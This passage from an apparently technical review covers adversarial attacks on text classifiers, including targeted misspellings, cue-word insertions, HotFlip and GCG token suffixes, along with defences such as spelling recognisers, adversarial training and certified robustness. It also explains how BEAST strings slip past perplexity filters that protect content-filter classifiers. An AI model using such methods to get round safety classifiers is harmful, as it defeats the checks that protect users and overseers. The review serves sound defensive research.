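A second argument starts from the fact that most of the volume of a ball with many dimensions lies near its surface. The outer 1% of the radius contains 1 − 0.99^*d* of the volume, where *d* is the number of dimensions, which is 3% in three dimensions and 95% in 300. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, suggest that texts may likewise crowd near the edges of the regions that a classifier has learned for each class, where a small change would move them into another class. They concede that the argument doesn't establish a cause. The surface of a ball also differs from the boundary between two classes.

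Neither argument applies neatly to text, because an attacker who edits a review can't change all its numbers slightly. In Kim's network, changing one word replaces all 300 numbers in that word's embedding, often with very different ones, and leaves the other words' embeddings unchanged.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the idea by training LSTM classifiers on IMDB reviews and Twitter messages, using word embeddings of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,100 dimensions. They attacked each classifier with a method based on TextFooler, then tested the edited texts on the other nine.

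| | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 91–95% | 79–82% |
| Accuracy on edits made for the same model | 22–33% | 56–67% |
| Accuracy on edits made for another model | 68–86% | 65–75% |

They conclude that an attack works well only on a model with the same embedding size. The experiment doesn't support this, because it doesn't include two separately trained models of the same size. Edits made for one model often transfer poorly to another, whatever their sizes. If size were the reason, edits should at least transfer better between models of similar size. On IMDB, this happened in only one direction. Edits made for the 900-dimensional model left the 950-dimensional model with lower accuracy (75%) than the 100-dimensional one (81%), but edits made for the 950-dimensional model left the 900-dimensional model with higher accuracy (82%) than the 100-dimensional one (79%).

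The results also do not show that more embedding dimensions make a text classifier more fragile. On IMDB, accuracy under a direct attack was 26% at 100 dimensions and 28% at 1,100. On Twitter, larger embeddings made the models somewhat harder to fool. Accuracy under attack rose from 56.4% to 65.4%, although ordinary accuracy was only about a point higher.

Geometry is more helpful for describing which words an attacker should change. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats embeddings as if they could vary continuously and applies the chain rule. The gradient of the loss for a word is the rate at which the loss changes with the classifier's confidence, multiplied by the rate at which the confidence changes with that word. The first factor is the same for every word in the text, so an attack that follows the gradient makes the largest changes to the words to which the classifier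 is most sensitive. In a film review, those will often be its cue words.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why classifiers come to rely on features that small changes can disrupt. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average is still above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. Training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness, so a classifier will use any feature that helps it predict the label, including features that are not robust.

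Cue words fit this definition well. Let *f* be −1 if a review contains "boring" and +1 if it doesn't. Suppose the word occurs in 20% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, and the two classes are equally common. The average of *y* × *f* is 0.90 for positive reviews and −0.60 for negative ones, or 0.15 overall, so the feature is useful. (Ilyas and colleagues also rescale each feature, which doesn't change the sign.) If an attacker inserts "boring" into every positive review and misspells it wherever it appears in a negative one, the feature has the wrong sign for every review and the average falls to −1.

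Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another label, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
3. They relabelled the image "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs.

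A network trained on the new training set classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, even though the set looks mislabelled to a person. A network trained normally scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%. When each class had its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible content was misleading, accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. The equivalent in text would be to add "boring" to favourable reviews, label them negative, and find that a model trained on them can classify genuine reviews.

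Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and later work has developed this argument. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls some of them "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights that correspond to no pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are broadly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many perturbations are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. "Historic" looks like the textual counterpart, because people do use the word to describe buildings, though it is far too small a part of such descriptions to make something a building.

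Trying an edit on other models trained on the same data tests whether it exploits a pattern in the data (a feature) or a bug in the model it was made for. Only an edit that exploits a pattern in the data should fool the other models as well.

### Which explanation fits which edit

Cue words explain insertions best. An inserted word is normally spelled correctly, so its tokens are familiar, and the tokens of the original words don't change. Unfamiliar tokens therefore can't explain the effect of "nobody" or "historic". Both words were typical of the target class in the training data, and "nobody" also transferred almost perfectly to another model trained on the same sentence pairs, as expected of a useful but fragile feature. Insertions chosen by testing candidates against one model, as in the "lovely film platform" example, don't fit this explanation. They may be closer to bugs, and an attacker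 with thousands of candidates would be expected to find some.

The effect of misspellings has more than one explanation. The best word to misspell depends largely on which words the classifier uses as cues. Sun and colleagues found that typos did serious harm in the words with the largest gradients and almost none in the words with the smallest. Typos disturb the tokens in both cases, so if that were enough to cause an error, the difference should have been much smaller. The best way to misspell the chosen word depends on tokenization and search, except against a word-level model, where different misspellings work nearly equally well.

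The accounts also disagree about a few things that researchers have partly measured:

| Test | Cue words | Tokens | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell a word that hardly affects the label | Little harm | Some harm | Little harm from a single try | About 1 point lost |
| Try typos chosen for BERT on other networks | They still hide the cue | Less harm, because other models split words differently | Less harm, because the search suited BERT | About 6 points lost, compared with 24 for BERT |
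| Read bytes instead of subwords, natural typos | No clear difference | Less harm | No clear difference | Less harm |
| Read characters instead of subwords, chosen typos | No clear difference | Less harm | More harm with more distinguishable strings | Lower accuracy, but from a lower start |

The second row suggests that only some of the damage from a misspelling transfers between models. Hiding an important word should hurt any model that relies on it, which would also explain why many of the misspellings that Gil and colleagues chose with their own classifier worked against Perspective too. The extra damage from an unlucky split of the word is specific to one model and its tokenizer.

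The last row is the weakest evidence in the table because the networks it compares differed in much more than their input. Nobody has yet repeated the TokSuite design with an attacker who searches for the most damaging edit. Researchers could distinguish between the three explanations by training byte-level and subword classifiers on an ordinary dataset and on a version in which no single word predicts the label, then attacking each classifier with insertions, random typos and chosen typos. If cue words are the cause, balancing the data should make insertions less effective against both kinds of model. If tokenization is the cause, both kinds of typo should do less harm to the byte-level models. If the attacker's search matters most, the byte-level models should have an advantage against random typos but lose much of it against chosen ones.

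## Defences and what they achieve

A developer can defend a classifier by repairing each text before classifying it, by training the classifier on edited texts, or by designing it to provably limit what an attacker can do. Each approach works much better against some edits than others.

### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser takes a sentence that may contain misspellings and predicts the correct word at each position. They trained it separately from the classifier, on film reviews with added typos. This training needs no sentiment labels, and one recogniser can serve several classifiers.

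The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, so swapping internal letters has no effect on it. A small LSTM then uses this representation and the surrounding words to choose from a list of 10,000 words. For words outside the list it often predicts "unknown", and the researchers tried three ways of handling that:

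- pass the original string to the classifier unchanged;
- replace it with "a", which is about equally common in both classes;
- use a second recogniser with a list of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.

The table shows results for BERT on SST, with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector, for comparison. The word error rate is the share of words a system gets wrong when nearly every word of four or more letters contains a typo.

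| In front of BERT | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no edit | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

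The last version raises BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack from 45.8% to 75.0% and lowers the attack success rate from 49% to 15%. It protects BERT slightly better than the version with a second recogniser, even though it makes about 50% more errors.

### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most protective

The explanation lies in the column headed "Sensitivity", which measures how much choice a recogniser leaves the attacker:

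sensitivity = number of distinct outputs the attacker can produce ÷ number of edits tried,

averaged over many sentences. Two outputs count as distinct only if the classifier receives them as different inputs.

A word recogniser that makes more errors can be the better defence if its errors are less varied. Suppose an attacker has 200 misspellings of one word, and two recognisers try to correct them. Recogniser A corrects 180 and turns the other 20 into 20 different wrong strings. Its error rate is 10%, and its sensitivity (the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of misspellings) is 21/200, or 10.5%. Recogniser B corrects only 160 and turns the other 40 into "a", so its error rate is 20% but its sensitivity is 2/200, or 1%. If each distinct wrong string has an independent 5% chance of changing the classifier's label, the attacker succeeds 64% of the time against A (1 − 0.95²⁰)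 and 5% of the time against B.

The word-level network already treats all unknown strings alike, so a recogniser that passes them on unchanged is no more sensitive than one that replaces them with "a". Both have a sensitivity of 11.3% and give 63.2% accuracy under one edit. The second recogniser turns some of those strings into different real words, which raises sensitivity to 13.1%. It makes the fewest recognition errors, but accuracy with it is only 59.6%, one point above the undefended network's 58.6%.

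Sensitivity is only comparable between recognisers facing the same kind of edit. Even a perfect recogniser produces one output, so its minimum sensitivity for "beautiful" is about 17% with the six possible swaps and 0.5% with the 208 possible additions. This is probably why the version that uses "a" scores 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for additions. Yet with that recogniser, BERT's accuracy stays at 88.3% after a swap but falls to 78.0% after an added letter.

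A spelling corrector can help the attacker. The corrector After the Deadline lowered accuracy under one edit from 58.6% to 55.8% for the word-level network, and from 56.6% to 48.5% for the network using words and characters. This is probably because it sometimes "corrects" a typo to the wrong word, so the attacker can look for a typo that it will change into a word that misleads the classifier.

Replacing unknown words with "a" also discards rare words that were spelled correctly. This lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 2 points on film reviews, where a rare name seldom decides the label. The drop was 5 points in a test on 200 sentence pairs, where BERT had to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, because names matter more in that task. When the attacker made one edit, leaving unknown words unchanged worked better on that task (84.5% against 82.5%).

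These figures already account for an attacker who tries every permitted edit against the recogniser and classifier together. But the rules forbid changes to the first and last letters, which the recogniser depends on most. An attacker could try to get around the defence by changing those letters, or by inserting correctly spelled words such as "historic", which even a perfect recogniser would leave alone.

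### Codes, filters and rewriting

Robust encodings, which Jones and colleagues proposed in 2020, apply the idea of low sensitivity more strictly. The system replaces a word and its likely misspellings with a single code, rather than guessing the right word, and the classifier learns from codes alone. If "inspire", "inspird" and every other permitted misspelling share a code, the attacker can't change the classifier's input by misspelling the word. Grouping more words under one code gives more protection but leaves the classifier with less information. For example, the real words "immortal" and "immoral" are one typo apart, so a system that is completely safe from that typo has to give both the same code, and the classifier can no longer distinguish them.

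A filter can instead remove inserted words before the text is classified. ONION, published by Qi and colleagues in 2021 as a defence against planted triggers, removes words that make a text improbable. It uses a language model to measure the perplexity of the whole text, then of the text with each word left out in turn. Suppose a review containing the trigger "cf" has a perplexity of 900. Leaving out "cf" lowers it to 150, while leaving out any other word never lowers it below 850. The filter deletes "cf" and passes the rest to the classifier.

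Perplexity filtering needs *n* + 1 measurements each time a text of *n* words is classified. Xu and colleagues, who devised the single-word attack based on κ, count this extra work as a drawback. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose words that fit the text. CLARE, for example, inserts words that are probable under a language model, and a planted trigger can be a company name. Filtering may also backfire against misspellings. "Inspird" is improbable, so the filter may delete it, which removes the evidence that the attacker wanted to hide from the classifier.

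A large language model could both correct misspellings and remove inserted words by rewriting each text in standard English before the classifier receives it. The value of this defence would again depend on how often the rewriting restores the original meaning and how many different rewritten texts an attacker can produce by varying the input. Rewriting may also produce a fluent sentence with a different correct label, a risk that simple correction mostly avoids. Putting a text into standard English would not obviously remove a true remark, such as one that a record label was "founded in 1996".

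### Training on edited texts

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the text. During training, the developer attacks the model to produce edited texts, gives them their original labels and trains the model on them. Classifying a text afterwards takes no longer than before.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-based news classifier on adversarial examples. For each training text, they computed the gradients once and made all the most damaging letter replacements at the same time, changing up to 20% of the characters. They then tested the classifier against a stronger attack, HotFlip's full beam search. They compared this training with two versions that need less computation, one using random letter changes and the other adding noise to the character embeddings. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula for accuracy under attack.

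| Training | Error on ordinary texts | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| With random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| With noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| With HotFlip's letter changes | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Training on HotFlip's edits helped most, and it also slightly reduced errors on ordinary texts. Training on random typos hardly helped, as expected if an attacker's typos differ from a typist's. But under attack, even the best version fails on more than two thirds of the texts it can otherwise classify. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test using a stronger search than the training did. Running a full beam search on every training text would take a lot of computation, so a patient attacker will usually search harder than the developer did. They also trained and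 tested on replacements only, because insertions and deletions take much longer to generate, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle a missing letter.

Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly expanded the training data with misspelled reviews that fooled the current model, and continued training until accuracy under attack stopped improving. They found that this gave almost no benefit for BERT.

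| Training | Accuracy, no edit | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| With random one-letter edits | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| With edits that fooled the model | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |

Adversarial training improved the model by 1.2 points against one edit but made it 4.4 points worse against two. Random edits made the model worse in both cases. The models had learned the training examples well but, according to the researchers, failed when the attacker misspelled other words.

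The third experiment concerns changed words rather than letters. Xu and colleagues continued training their classifiers with three kinds of single-word replacement. For half of each batch, they used gradients to choose the word and position most likely to cause an error. The other half was a random mixture of unaltered texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts with a "special" word, one at least 2.7 times as frequent in some other class as in the text's own. The table gives the success rate of their single-word attack on BERT, including results for A2T, an existing adversarial training method.

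| Extra training | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random replacements | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
| Their three kinds of replacement | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

After the training, BERT's ordinary accuracy rose by 0.6 points on AG News and fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points on the other datasets. Combining the two figures shows that its accuracy under this attack rose from 16% to 63% on AG News and from 6% to 33% on MR. The training also lowered the success rate of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE in 20 of 24 comparisons, even though those attacks can change several words.

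### Why training helped in one case and hardly at all in another

Part of the difference comes from the tests. HotFlip could change up to a tenth of a text's characters and initially succeeded 98% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. Pruthi and colleagues allowed only one edit. Although the HotFlip model improved more with adversarial training, it was then only 28% accurate under attack, compared with 47% for Pruthi and colleagues' BERT.

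The variety of edits probably matters more. The single-word attack uses a list of 50 words, and cue words such as "online" work against many texts. A classifier trained on business news that often contains "online" can learn to rely on the word less, even in business news it has never seen. Misspellings don't repeat in this way. BERT splits each one into its own set of pieces, so learning that "ins", "##pi" and "##rd" can stand for "inspire" helps little with misspellings of "relentless". The HotFlip classifier fell between these cases. It composes words from characters, which may let it apply what it learns about a wrong letter in one word to other words. It also had 120,000 news items to learn from, whereas SST has fewer than 12,000 sentences in total.

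A small training set may also explain the difference between news and film reviews in the single-word experiment. Xu and colleagues measured ρ, the share of text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the text's classification, separately on training and test texts. For BERT on MR, the extra training raised ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% on training reviews, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test reviews. About 17% of BERT's 30,000 vocabulary entries, or roughly 5,000 words, could therefore still flip a new review on average. On AG News, the gap was much smaller, with ρ reaching 97.4% on training texts and 94.1% on test texts.

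Improving ρ can do little to stop an attacker who needs only one word that works. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ρ on MR test reviews rose from 72.7% to 79.6%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.4%.

Training on replacements that no reader has checked can also teach a classifier to ignore evidence that a reader would use. In film reviews, the special words for the positive class are likely to include words such as "dreadful", which could replace "delightful" in a review still labelled "positive". The small changes in ordinary accuracy suggest that such training did little harm to BERT, but they don't measure whether the classifier still responds correctly when a single changed word reverses a review's meaning.

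### Training against one edit may not stop another

An attacker who knows how a developer trained the model can switch to a different edit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested this in 2026 on models that score text, including a reranker, which scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. A reranker isn't a classifier, but the problem is similar because a two-class classifier also computes a score, which it compares with a threshold.

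The training adds a penalty to the loss only when an edited text *x′* scores higher than the original *x*. The penalty is a constant times the square of the increase, *s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*). An edit that raises a score from 2.0 to 2.5 adds 0.25 times that constant.

The table shows two attacks on the reranker. In the first, the attacker uses HotFlip's gradients to swap tokens in an irrelevant passage until it outranks the other passages. The attacker may take up to 512 steps, and failed attacks count as 512 steps in the average. In the second, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises at all.

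| Training | Token swaps: success | Average steps | Inserted sentence: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| On simple character and word edits | 95.2% | 106 | 23.0% |
| On HotFlip's token swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| On inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.20% |
| On a combination of methods | 94.5% | 151 | 0.32% |

Training on token swaps almost tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed but did nothing against an inserted sentence. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that attack but made token swaps slightly easier. Combining the two methods and adding noise to the embeddings helped against both attacks and raised the reranker's average score on ordinary search tasks from 61.5 to 62.4. In models that score chatbot answers, however, training on inserted text also gave some protection against swaps.

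The high success rates for swaps are partly due to the generous limit of 512 steps. The same models look far more robust with a smaller limit, so the number of steps an attack needs is more informative here than its success rate. The number of steps matters less to this attacker than to someone editing a film review, because an irrelevant passage stays irrelevant even when it is full of odd tokens.

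### Voting over masked copies

A better search might still find an edit that defeats any of the defences described so far. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the label of a given text.

One way to obtain such a proof is to classify many copies of the text, each with most of its words hidden, and choose the label that most copies receive. RanMASK, for example, keeps *k* randomly chosen words of an *n*-word text in each copy and replaces the others with a mask symbol.

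Suppose an attacker replaces *d* of the words. Pair each copy of the original with the copy of the edited text that shows the same positions. If all the replaced words are hidden, the two copies are identical and must receive the same label. The share of copies for which this holds is

C(*n* − *d*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. With 20 words, two of them visible and one replaced, this is C(19, 2)/C(20, 2) = 171/190 = 0.9. The attacker can influence at most a tenth of the votes. If more than 60% of the copies originally voted for the correct label, more than 50% still do after the edit, whatever the new word is.

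| Words replaced | Copies that hide them all | Share of votes that guarantees the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | above 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | above 69.5% |
| 3 | 71.6% | above 78.4% |
| 4 | 63.2% | above 86.8% |
| 5 | 55.3% | above 94.7% |
| 6 | 47.9% | no share is enough |

Showing more words makes each copy easier to classify but weakens the proof. If each copy shows *k* of the text's *n* words and the attacker replaces one word, the share of identical pairs is 1 − *k*/*n*. When the copies show ten of 20 words, the attacker can influence half the votes, and even a unanimous vote proves nothing. The method therefore suits tasks where a few words are enough to identify the class. Two random words may well be enough to identify a news item as sport, but they are often not enough to tell whether a film reviewer liked the film.

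The required share refers to all possible copies. A 20-word text has only 190 of them at *k* = 2, so a program could check them all. Longer texts have far too many, so the program samples some and calculates a lower limit for the true share. If 65% of 1,000 sampled copies get the same label, the true share is above 60% with roughly 99.9% confidence, which is just enough for one replaced word. If 65% of 100 copies do, the lower limit is about 50%, and the program can't certify the text.

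This proof covers misspellings as well as new words if the program masks whole words, because "inspird" then counts as one replaced word however the tokenizer splits it. The proof does not cover an inserted space, which turns one word into two.

The guarantee covers every possible replacement, including those that change the correct label. If a sentiment classifier has a certificate for one replaced word on "this was a good movie", it must give the same label to "this was a bad movie". Such a certificate is usually desirable for a long news item, but for a short review it may guarantee that the classifier will make a mistake. This is a good reason to limit some certificates to synonyms, although the developer then has to predict which synonyms an attacker will use.

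### Why insertions need a different proof

The masking proof compares copies that show the same word positions, but inserting a word changes those positions. Adding one word to the 20-word text makes it 21 words long. A copy that hides the new word then shows two original words and 19 masks, while the matching copy of the original has 18 masks. Because these inputs differ, they are not guaranteed to receive the same label.

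Deleting the hidden words instead of masking them solves this problem, because both copies then contain only the same two words. Of the 210 ways to choose two words from 21, 190 leave out the new word, and these give the same 190 copies that the original text produces. The correct label therefore keeps at least 190/210, or 90.5%, of its original share of the votes. An original share above 55.3% guarantees the label against any one inserted word.

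RS-Del uses random deletion to certify robustness to changes within a given edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. *Text-CRS* describes it as a defence for sequence classifiers, such as those that detect malware from a program's bytes. In principle, the same approach applied to letters would cover the misspellings in this field, including those that add a space, but the classifier would then have to recognise a topic or an opinion from text with many letters missing.

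Text-CRS has a separate proof for each of four kinds of edit. It also takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the text, but chooses the alterations to suit the kind of edit. The last column gives the best certified accuracy for BERT on AG News, which is the share of test texts that the system classified correctly with a proof. An undefended BERT classified 93.7% correctly.

| Edit | How the copies differ | What the proof limits | Certified accuracy |
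|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | How far down the lists of synonyms the attacker may go, added up over all words | 92.8% |
| Reordering | Shuffled words | Total distance the words move | 95.6% |
| Insertion | Shuffled words and random noise in the embeddings | Distance the words move, and change in the embeddings | 93.6% |
| Deletion | Shuffled words, some of them blanked out | Distance the words move, and number of words deleted | 94.6% |

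These percentages look good, but they don't include the size of the edits that the proofs cover, and certified accuracy falls as the required limit rises. Some of the limits are easy to interpret. A total of 200 for a 50-word text means the attacker may replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms. A limit of two deletions lets the attacker delete two words, if the resulting shifts in position also stay within their limit.

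The limit for insertions is harder to interpret. Text-CRS keeps texts at a fixed length, so its proof treats a text with an inserted word as the original text with its last word replaced and the order changed. One theorem limits the reordering, another limits the replacement, and a third shows that both guarantees hold together. For the replacement, the limit is

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

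where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 1 and shares of 95% and 5%, *R* is about 1.64.

The certified limit is a distance between embeddings, not a number of words. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, for BERT, a limit of 2 would cover about 53% of random insertions if the new word comes from the five nearest neighbours of the word it displaces, and about 11% if it comes from the nearest 50. An attacker choosing freely from the vocabulary will usually exceed the limit. Stronger noise raises the limit but makes the texts harder to classify. For an LSTM on IMDB, certified accuracy for insertions fell from 82.2% with the weakest noise to 71.4% with the strongest.

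The proofs also require a lot of computation. In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues classified 100,000 altered copies of each text to reach 99.9% confidence, and they evaluated only 500 texts per dataset. They left out misspellings, saying that a spelling checker can easily correct them. They cite work on word recognition by Pruthi and colleagues, but even with the best recogniser in that work, a single misspelling lowered BERT's accuracy from 88.3% to 75.0%.

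### A bound that covers only synonyms

Some certificates need no voting. They calculate how far a network's output can move when its inputs change by a given amount. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit both the slope of the output and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If *M* is the largest possible slope for an input number, *T* the largest possible curvature and δ the change in the input, the output changes by at most

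*M*|δ| + ½*T*δ².

With *M* = 2, *T* = 4 and δ = 0.1, the most a score can change is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. If the correct class leads by 0.5, the label is safe, because the correct class's score can fall by at most 0.22 and a rival's can rise by at most 0.22, which reduces the lead by at most 0.44. The full formula adds up such terms over all the input numbers and pairs of them. During training, a penalty keeps *M* and *T* small.

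The curvature term can't tighten this guarantee. *M* already limits the slope everywhere, so the output can't change by more than *M*|δ|, or 0.20 in the example. Penalising curvature may still produce a smoother network that is harder to attack, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

Bouri and colleagues tested the method on LSTM and convolutional networks, allowing up to eight close neighbours of each word as synonyms. On a collection of questions sorted into ten topics, they took 1,000 texts that the convolutional network had already classified correctly and found that it still classified 90.7% of them correctly under one particular synonym attack. They define this figure as "certified robust accuracy", although it is not the share of texts with a proof of robustness. The method lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from 72.6% to 63.3%, so the network would classify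 about 57% of all texts correctly under that attack (0.633 × 0.907). On IMDB, the LSTM lost only 0.7 points of ordinary accuracy and kept 92.4% of its correct answers under the same attack.

The method assumes that a text keeps its length, so it does not cover insertions or deletions. The proof also excludes a misspelled word unless its embedding is close enough to the original word's. An attacker could therefore make a change the proof does not cover by adding a word instead of substituting synonyms.

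## Large language models as classifiers

Most of the attacks described so far targeted BERT or smaller networks. Large language models have far more parameters and learned from far more text, presumably including many typos, so they might be harder to fool.

A developer can fine-tune a large language model to classify text, replacing the part that predicts the next token with a layer that gives one score per class. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and list the possible labels in a prompt. Researchers have tested fine-tuned models mainly with deliberately chosen edits and prompted models mainly with random typos, so a difference between their results may come from either the models or the edits.

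### Ten extra tokens at the end of a text

The most thorough study of model size is by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned models from two families on 20,000 examples per task. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. They are useful for comparing sizes because they share an architecture and were trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on 18 trillion tokens. The tasks included judging IMDB film reviews and separating spam from legitimate email.

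The main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds ten tokens to the end of a text:

1. It starts with ten arbitrary tokens and computes the gradient of the loss for each.
2. For each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacement tokens, which gives 2,560 possible single changes.
3. It tests 128 of these changes on the model, keeps the best, and starts the next round.

This is much like the search for a universal trigger, but it runs separately for each text, so the tokens only have to work on that text.

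The added tokens are usually gibberish. One legitimate email in Howe and colleagues' study is an automatic notice about a failed download, and the string added after it includes "debtors", "rheumatoid", "pharmacological" and "bijection". The first three words would suit spam about loans or medicines, as the cue-word explanation predicts, but "bijection" would not. The researchers checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand to confirm that the original labels were still correct.

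| Task | Models | Accuracy without attack, smallest and largest | Effect of size on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Pythia | 86.1%, 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| IMDB | Qwen2.5 | 95.0%, 96.5% | Some improvement |
| Spam | Pythia | 98.0%, 99.0% | No steady improvement |
| Spam | Qwen2.5 | 99.5%, 99.5% | No improvement |

On IMDB, the smallest Pythia model's accuracy fell to almost zero under attack, while the largest model's stayed at or above about 76% (0.955 × 0.8). On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Model size made no difference in a simpler task, deciding which of two words is longer. Results for two other attacks were also mixed.

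The success rates for IMDB and Spam can't be compared, because Howe and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attack for each task so that the rates would not all be near 0% or 100%. For the same reason, "under 20%" is not a limit on an attacker's possible success rate against the largest model.

Size mattered less within the Qwen2.5 family, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that the huge training set also contributed. If so, a small model trained on a great deal of text may already have much of the robustness that a Pythia model gains from being larger.

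Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions about scale. Howe and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2024), who found some improvement with size against a word-substitution attack, and Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who suggest that letting a model do more computation before it answers can make it more robust.

Another attack, BEAST, shows that the added text doesn't have to look improbable to software. It builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, choosing from tokens to which a small language model assigns high probability. With a beam width of seven and seven continuations per string, it tests about 1,200 versions of a text (25 × 49) and needs no gradients. On a random sample of texts, its strings got past a perplexity filter. Classifiers that serve as content filters have the same weakness.

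### What more computing power buys

As an attacker runs GCG for more rounds, using more computation, the attack's success rate rises smoothly for models of every size. Larger Pythia models took more rounds to fool than smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

Each query to a larger model takes more computation, so attacking it can take more computation even if the model is no more robust. For example, if two models both give way after 100 rounds, but one has ten times as many parameters and needs ten times as much computation per query, attacking that one takes ten times as much computation. To allow for this, Howe and colleagues divided the computation used in the attack by the computation used in the model's original training. By that measure, larger models were still harder to attack in most comparisons, though not all.

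They then tried adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, when the pool held only 1,000 altered texts. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

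Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned from fewer examples. But each round took so much more computation that the total was also higher. For example, if a large model needs four rounds where a small one needs eight, but each round takes 100 times as much computation, training the large model takes 50 times as much computation overall.

This training helped far more than training on misspellings had helped BERT. One reason may be that the ten tokens always came at the end, so a model could learn to give the end of a text less weight. Howe and colleagues tested whether the protection lasted when the attack changed:

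| Change after training against GCG | Result |
|---|---|
| BEAST instead of GCG, still at the end | Models of all sizes kept much of their protection |
| Tokens 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of it, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Tokens at the start of the text | No model was reliably protected |

The last test was expensive, so it used only one training run per model. Still, an attacker could apparently undo much of the benefit by moving the same kind of string from the end of an email to the beginning. A developer would have to train on insertions in many positions, and these results don't show how much that would cost.

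### Who gains when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also asked how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding on 2% of texts as the developer spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

attack cost = *c* × (training cost)^*s*.

The slope *s* was below 1 for every model size studied. For example, if *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the attacker needs 10 units when the developer uses 100 for training, and 20 when the developer uses 400. If both increase their use fourfold from 10 and 100, the attacker has 40 units but needs only 20, and can therefore succeed on more than 2% of texts.

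The gap narrowed as the models grew. For the Pythia models on the spam task, the lines for larger models were higher (a larger *c* in the formula), so the same amount of training compute forced the attacker to use more compute. If the trend continues, attacking very large models could eventually take more compute than defending them.

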